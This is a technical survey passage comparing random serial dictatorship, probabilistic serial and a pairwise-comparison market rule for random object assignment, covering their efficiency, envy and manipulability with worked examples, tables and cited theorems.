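In *An Application of Fixed-point Theory to Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl (2014) claimed that some rule for rankings with ties is anonymous, neutral, SD-efficient, weakly SD-envy-free and weakly strategyproof. Katta and Sethuraman's theorem does not rule this out, since it assumes the strong form of envy-freeness. But Brandl withdrew the note about a month after posting it, so it does not establish that such a rule exists. The same method was supposed to produce a voting rule that a later theorem, co-authored by Brandl, proves impossible.

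The argument starts from an arbitrary SD-efficient rule and a fixed utility function for each ranking. Wherever an agent can gain by lying, the argument adjusts the rule to move the outcome slightly towards an assignment that gives her a favourite object. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, if this adjustment is a continuous map from a suitable set of rules to itself, it leaves some rule unchanged, and nobody should be able to gain by lying under that rule.

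The faulty step seems to be continuity. If two agents can gain by lying at the same profile, the map has to favour one of them, and a tiny change in the rule can switch which one, so its output jumps. Favouring both would remove the jump, but the two adjustments could then cancel out, leaving the rule unchanged even though both agents could still gain by lying.

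## How far the two rules fall short

An impossibility theorem shows only that a rule fails at some preference profile. A college choosing between random serial dictatorship (RSD) and probabilistic serial (PS) also wants to know how often each rule fails and how much students lose when it does. Most known results on these questions assume strict rankings.

### How often RSD leaves a trade unmade

RSD fails SD-efficiency whenever its matrix contains a trading cycle. Manea (2009), in *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship*, proves that the share of strict profiles at which RSD is SD-efficient tends to zero as the numbers of agents and objects grow together.

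Manea calls an object special if every Pareto-efficient assignment gives it to someone who ranks it first. Suppose a profile has no special object. For every object x, some efficient assignment gives x to an agent who prefers another object y. RSD produces every efficient assignment with positive probability, so this agent sometimes receives x under RSD, and y → x is a link. Every object therefore has a link leading to it, and following the links backwards eventually closes a trading cycle. So RSD can be SD-efficient only if some object is special. Special objects are rare in large problems, because many agents rank any given object high but not first, and one of them usually gets it under some order of the agents.

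Manea also considers objects that differ in popularity. Agents draw their rankings at random from the top down, with chances proportional to popularity weights. The probability that RSD is SD-efficient still goes to zero if the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest stays bounded. Some such limit is necessary, because RSD is SD-efficient when everyone has the same ranking.

With ties, the argument about special objects still works if "ranks it first" becomes "has it in her best class". But Manea's counting covers only strict rankings, and the conclusion fails for some kinds of ties. If all agents sort the objects only into acceptable and unacceptable, ex post efficiency and SD-efficiency coincide, so RSD is SD-efficient at every profile, however large.

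Manea also studies a fixed number of object types with many copies of each, like seats at schools. If there are at least three types and the supply of each is proportional to its popularity, nearly everyone gets her first choice in a large problem. Yet the probability that RSD is SD-efficient again tends to zero. A matrix is SD-inefficient even if the only beneficial trades involve a millionth of a chance, so the inefficiency need not hurt anyone much.

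### Many copies of each object

Che and Kojima (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*, show that the difference between an agent's chances of getting each object type under RSD and under PS tends to zero as q, the number of copies of each type, grows. The list of types is fixed, and the number of agents with each ranking, divided by q, must converge to a limit. Agents rank the types strictly, so the only ties are among copies of the same type.

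RSD is equivalent to giving each agent a random arrival time between 0 and 1 and letting her take a copy of her favourite remaining type when she arrives. In a short interval of length δ, about a share δ of the agents arrive, and each takes a whole copy. Under PS, all the agents are present, and each eats δ of a copy. With many agents, the amounts taken of each type are nearly equal under the two rules, so each type runs out at nearly the same time. An agent's chance of getting a type is the length of time for which it is her best available one, so her chances are also nearly the same.

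In Che and Kojima's example, there are 4q agents and q copies each of objects a and b. Half the agents prefer a to b, half prefer b to a, and all prefer either object to nothing. PS gives each agent her favourite with probability 1/2 and never gives her the other object. Under RSD, the first 2q agents take all the objects, and if K of them prefer a, then |K − q| agents get their second choice. Each agent's chance of getting her second choice is 1/12 when q = 1 and about 0.1/√q when q is large, or about 1% with 100 copies of each object.

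The chance never reaches zero, so a trading cycle remains for every q. Che and Kojima prove more generally that when the numbers of agents and objects are multiplied by the same factor, RSD is SD-efficient either for every factor or for none. Their theorem is compatible with Manea's, which is about whether any trade remains, however small. Manea's main theorem lets the number of types grow, while Che and Kojima hold it fixed. College rooms that differ in floor, noise and light are closer to Manea's setting, and school seats are closer to Che and Kojima's.

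The number of copies must also grow for every object. If c and d gain copies while a and b keep one each, the four agents who want only a and b still get their second choice with probability 1/12, though they make up a shrinking share of the population.

Che and Kojima's theorem does not cover ties between types, but the running profile suggests that it may extend to them. Suppose q agents report {a,b} > c, q report a > b > c and q report a > c > b, with q copies of each object. Extended probabilistic serial (EPS) gives each agent in the first group a or b with probability 3/4 for any q. Under RSD with ties kept open, this probability is 5/6 for q = 1 and approaches 3/4 as q grows. When q is large, the other two groups use up a after about half of all agents have chosen, while the first group receives b. The copies of b then run out after about three quarters of all agents have chosen, so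 about 3/4 of the first group receives a or b.

The gain from hiding a tie also shrinks as q grows. If one agent in the first group reports a > b > c under EPS, her chance of getting a or b rises by 1/(8q + 4). This is 1/12 for q = 1, but only about 0.12 percentage points for q = 100.

Some inefficiency can remain even in large markets. Che and Kojima also consider agents who know their own ranking but not which of two object types is more popular. In one state 60% prefer a, in the other 60% prefer b, and the states are equally likely. There are four agents per copy of each type. Under PS, and under RSD in the limit, each agent expects to get her favourite with probability 9/20 and the other object with probability 1/20. A different assignment would give her the favourite with probability 1/2 and never the other object. Che and Kojima prove that, under this kind of uncertainty, no strategyproof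 rule is always SD-efficient, even in the limit.

Other rules converge as well. Liu and Pycia (2012), in *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives in Large Markets*, also assume strict rankings over a fixed set of types. They prove that all rules that treat equals equally and are efficient and strategyproof in the limit give the same chances in large markets, provided no small group can much affect anyone else's lottery. Che and Tercieux (2018), in *Payoff equivalence of efficient mechanisms in large matching markets*, draw preferences at random and find broad conditions under which all Pareto-efficient rules, including a serial dictatorship in a fixed order, lead to the same distribution of utilities in the limit.

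### What PS can cost in expected utility

Although PS is SD-efficient for strict rankings, another assignment may be better for everyone once the utilities are known. *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2025) gives this example, with the objects renamed here. All three agents rank a > b > c, so PS gives each an equal chance of every object. The alternative gives b to agent 3 and tosses a coin to decide which of the other two gets a and which gets c.

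| | Utilities of a, b, c | Expected utility under PS | Under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3, 1.1, 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 3, 1.1, 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 3, 2.9, 1 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

An assignment is within a factor γ of efficiency if no other assignment gives every agent at least γ times her expected utility and some agent more than that. Here the alternative multiplies everyone's expected utility by at least 2/1.7, or about 1.18. Garg and colleagues prove that with n agents, PS is always within a factor of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, which is at most ln n + 1. The sum is about 1.83 for three agents and 5.19 for a hundred.

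For a hundred students, this means no assignment can multiply everyone's expected utility by more than 5.19, though a single student could still gain far more by leaving others worse off. The factor also depends on where each agent's utility scale starts. The theorem requires utilities of zero or more. Subtracting 1 from every utility in the table leaves the agents' choices unchanged but raises the factor from 1.18 to 1.43.

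The proof starts with the t-th object to run out under PS. The n agents together eat n objects per unit of time, so this object lasts at least until time t/n. Until then, every agent eats only objects she likes at least as much as this one, so her expected utility under PS is at least t/n times her utility for it. In any other assignment, a probability p of getting the object therefore adds at most p × n/t times her PS utility. Each object's probabilities sum to 1 across agents, so the ratios of the agents' new utilities to their PS utilities sum to at most n × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n). The average ratio is at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, so the ratios can't all exceed this bound.

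Garg and colleagues report that Immorlica and colleagues (2017) found profiles at which everyone's utility could rise by a factor proportional to ln n, so the bound has the right order of growth. Total utility can fall short by more, a factor of order √n, but that comparison needs a common scale for the agents' utilities.

Unlike Manea's theorem, the bound covers ties. Garg and colleagues allow equal utilities and let PS use any strict ranking consistent with them. The proof also works for EPS, because when an object runs out at time T, every agent has a total probability of at least T for objects she likes at least as much. However, PS can meet the bound even when a tie is broken badly. In the running profile, it does so when the software stores agent 1's tie as a > b > c, although the resulting matrix is not even ex post efficient.

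A similar bound limits what an agent can gain by lying. Garg and colleagues report a 2024 proof by Wang, Wei and Zhang that no false report multiplies an agent's expected utility under PS by more than 1.5. In the running profile, agent 1 can multiply her expected utility under EPS by 10/9 by hiding her tie, if c is worth nothing to her.

### How strong envy can be under RSD

The envy ratio is an agent's expected utility from another agent's lottery divided by her expected utility from her own, again with utilities of zero or more. If agent 2 in the running profile has utilities of 10, 9 and 0, her envy ratio towards agent 1 under RSD is 7.5/6.5, or about 1.15. It approaches 5/4 as her utility for b approaches her utility for a.

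*Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* proves that the ratio never exceeds √2, or about 1.41, for any number of agents. An example in *Breaking the Envy Cycle* (2023) comes arbitrarily close to this bound. Agents 1 and 2 want only a or b, with agent 1 slightly preferring a and agent 2 slightly preferring b. All the other agents rank k equally good objects first, then a, then b.

Suppose agents arrive at random times between 0 and 1, and let p be k divided by the number of agents. In a large problem the k objects run out at about time p, and a is taken immediately afterwards. Agent 2 gets neither a nor b only if agent 1 arrives after time p and takes b before agent 2 arrives, which has probability (1 − p)²/2. Agent 1 gets neither if she arrives after time p and agent 2 has already taken b, which has probability (1 − p²)/2. With p = √2 − 1, agent 2 gets a or b with probability about 0.83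 and agent 1 with probability about 0.59, so the ratio is √2.

The proof of the upper bound assumes that agents break ties by a fixed rule, so it covers the naive version of RSD, in which an indifferent agent may take an object that someone else needs. For the version that keeps ties open, a simpler argument from the same paper still gives a bound of 2. The argument pairs each order in which agent A chooses before agent B with the order in which they trade places. In the final assignment of either order, A and B could swap objects without affecting anyone who chose before both of them. So when A chooses before B, she could have whatever B gets in either order, and her utility v is at least her utility for each of those objects. Over the two orders, B's objects are worth at most 2v to A in total, and her own are worth at least v.

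### Simulations

Hosseini, Larson and Cohen (2018), in *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule*, drew 1,000 strict profiles at random for each pairing of agent and object numbers, and ran both rules on each profile. The share of profiles at which the rules agree fell towards zero as the number of agents grew. The share at which PS dominates RSD for everyone also fell towards zero when there were as many objects as agents. The proportion of agents with some envy under RSD rose with the number of agents. At almost every profile with more than five agents and more than five objects, some agent could gain by lying under PS, for some utilities.

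Hosseini and colleagues conclude that RSD is perhaps the better choice when there are at least as many objects as agents. The manipulation figures support this more strongly than the efficiency figures do. PS rarely dominates RSD because it usually helps some agents and hurts others, but Manea's theorem implies that some other assignment still dominates RSD at nearly every large profile.

Pathak (2006) compared the rules on data for about 8,000 students applying to New York City schools, and PS did slightly better. Manea reports that the PS lottery dominated the RSD lottery for about 50% of the students, the reverse held for about 6%, and SD could not rank the two lotteries for the rest. Che and Kojima add that the differences were small, as their theorem predicts when schools have many seats.

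No comparable simulation with ties between different objects seems to exist. One would be feasible, because EPS is quick to compute and sampling orders gives an estimate of RSD.

### Both rules by pairwise comparison

Pairwise comparison (PC) ranks one lottery above another if it is more likely to give the better object, and it reveals losses that SD does not. In an example from Becker and colleagues, agents 1, 2 and 3 rank a > b > c > d and agent 4 ranks b > a > c > d.

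| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 to 3 under PS | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agents 1 to 3 under the alternative | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 5/24 |
| Agent 4 under PS | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agent 4 under the alternative | 0 | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 |

Agent 4 exchanges her 1/4 chance of c for equal chances of b and d, and the others make the opposite exchange. All four agents prefer the result by PC, agents 1 to 3 by 1/288 and agent 4 by 1/32. Against a draw from their PS lottery, agents 1 to 3 do slightly better with c than with an even chance of b or d, while agent 4, who already gets her favourite half the time under PS, does worse with c. SD does not rank the old and new lotteries for any agent.

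Becker and colleagues report that Morawski (2022) sampled thousands of profiles and found that, with four agents, PS allowed an alternative that everyone strictly prefers by PC at more than a quarter of them. With seven agents, it did so at more than 90%. With five agents, the margin can exceed 1/3, which makes an agent at least twice as likely to do better under the alternative as to do worse. RSD falls short more often and by larger margins. Because PC doesn't measure how strong preferences are, these figures can't be converted into losses of utility.

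*Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility* (Brandt, 2026) lists the smallest numbers of agents for which each rule can fail on strict rankings. A random assignment is popular if no other random assignment wins an expected majority vote against it.

| Rule | PC-efficiency | PC-envy-freeness |
|---|---|---|
| RSD | fails from 4 agents | fails from 7 agents |
| PS | fails from 4 agents | always holds |
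| Popular random assignments | always holds | fails from 5 agents |
| Market-based rule | always holds | always holds |

### A market in probability shares

The market-based rule in the last row, which Becker and colleagues call PCHZ, adapts Hylland and Zeckhauser's market so that agents report only rankings. Each agent gets 1/n of the artificial money, and the cheapest object has price 0. She buys the best lottery she can afford according to PC, choosing the cheapest if several are equally good. The prices must be set so that the agents together buy exactly one of each object. Becker and colleagues prove that such prices always exist, even when agents report ties.

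No agent envies another by PC, because everyone has the same budget and could have bought any other agent's lottery. The outcome is also PC-efficient. Any lottery an agent prefers to her own costs more, and any lottery she likes equally costs at least as much. An assignment that was better for someone and worse for nobody would therefore cost more in total, which is impossible because every assignment includes exactly one of each object and so has the same total cost.

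In the running profile, a costs 2/3, b costs 1/3 and c is free. Agent 1 buys b for certain, and agents 2 and 3 each buy an even chance of a or c. Agent 2 does not PC-envy agent 1, because her lottery gives her something better than b half the time and something worse half the time. But if her utilities are 10, 9 and 0, her lottery is worth 5 to her and agent 1's is worth 9. The envy ratio is 1.8, well above the maximum under RSD. Under EPS, her lottery would be worth 7.25 and she would envy no one. PC-envy-freeness thus offers little protection to an agent who holds some preferences much more strongly than others.

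The rule is also not strategyproof, because an agent can gain by reporting a false tie. In another of Becker and colleagues' examples, agent 1 ranks a > b > c, agent 2 ranks a > c > b and agent 3 ranks b > a > c. If all report truthfully, agent 1 gets a or c with probability 1/2 each. If she reports {a,b} > c instead, a and b both cost 1/2, and she gets each object with probability 1/3. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, her expected utility rises from 5 to about 6.3. Under PC she is indifferent between the two lotteries, so this lie does not violate the PC version of strategyproofness.

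The prices may also be hard to compute. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's original market, where agents report utilities, even approximating the equilibrium is PPAD-hard once each agent's utilities can take four different values. PPAD-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of fixed-point problems with no known fast method. Exact equilibria can involve irrational probabilities. Brandt lists it as an open question whether either difficulty arises under PC. An organiser who has numerical utilities and can accept approximate efficiency can use a fast algorithm from Garg and colleagues, which finds an envy-free assignment within a factor of about 1.44 of efficiency.
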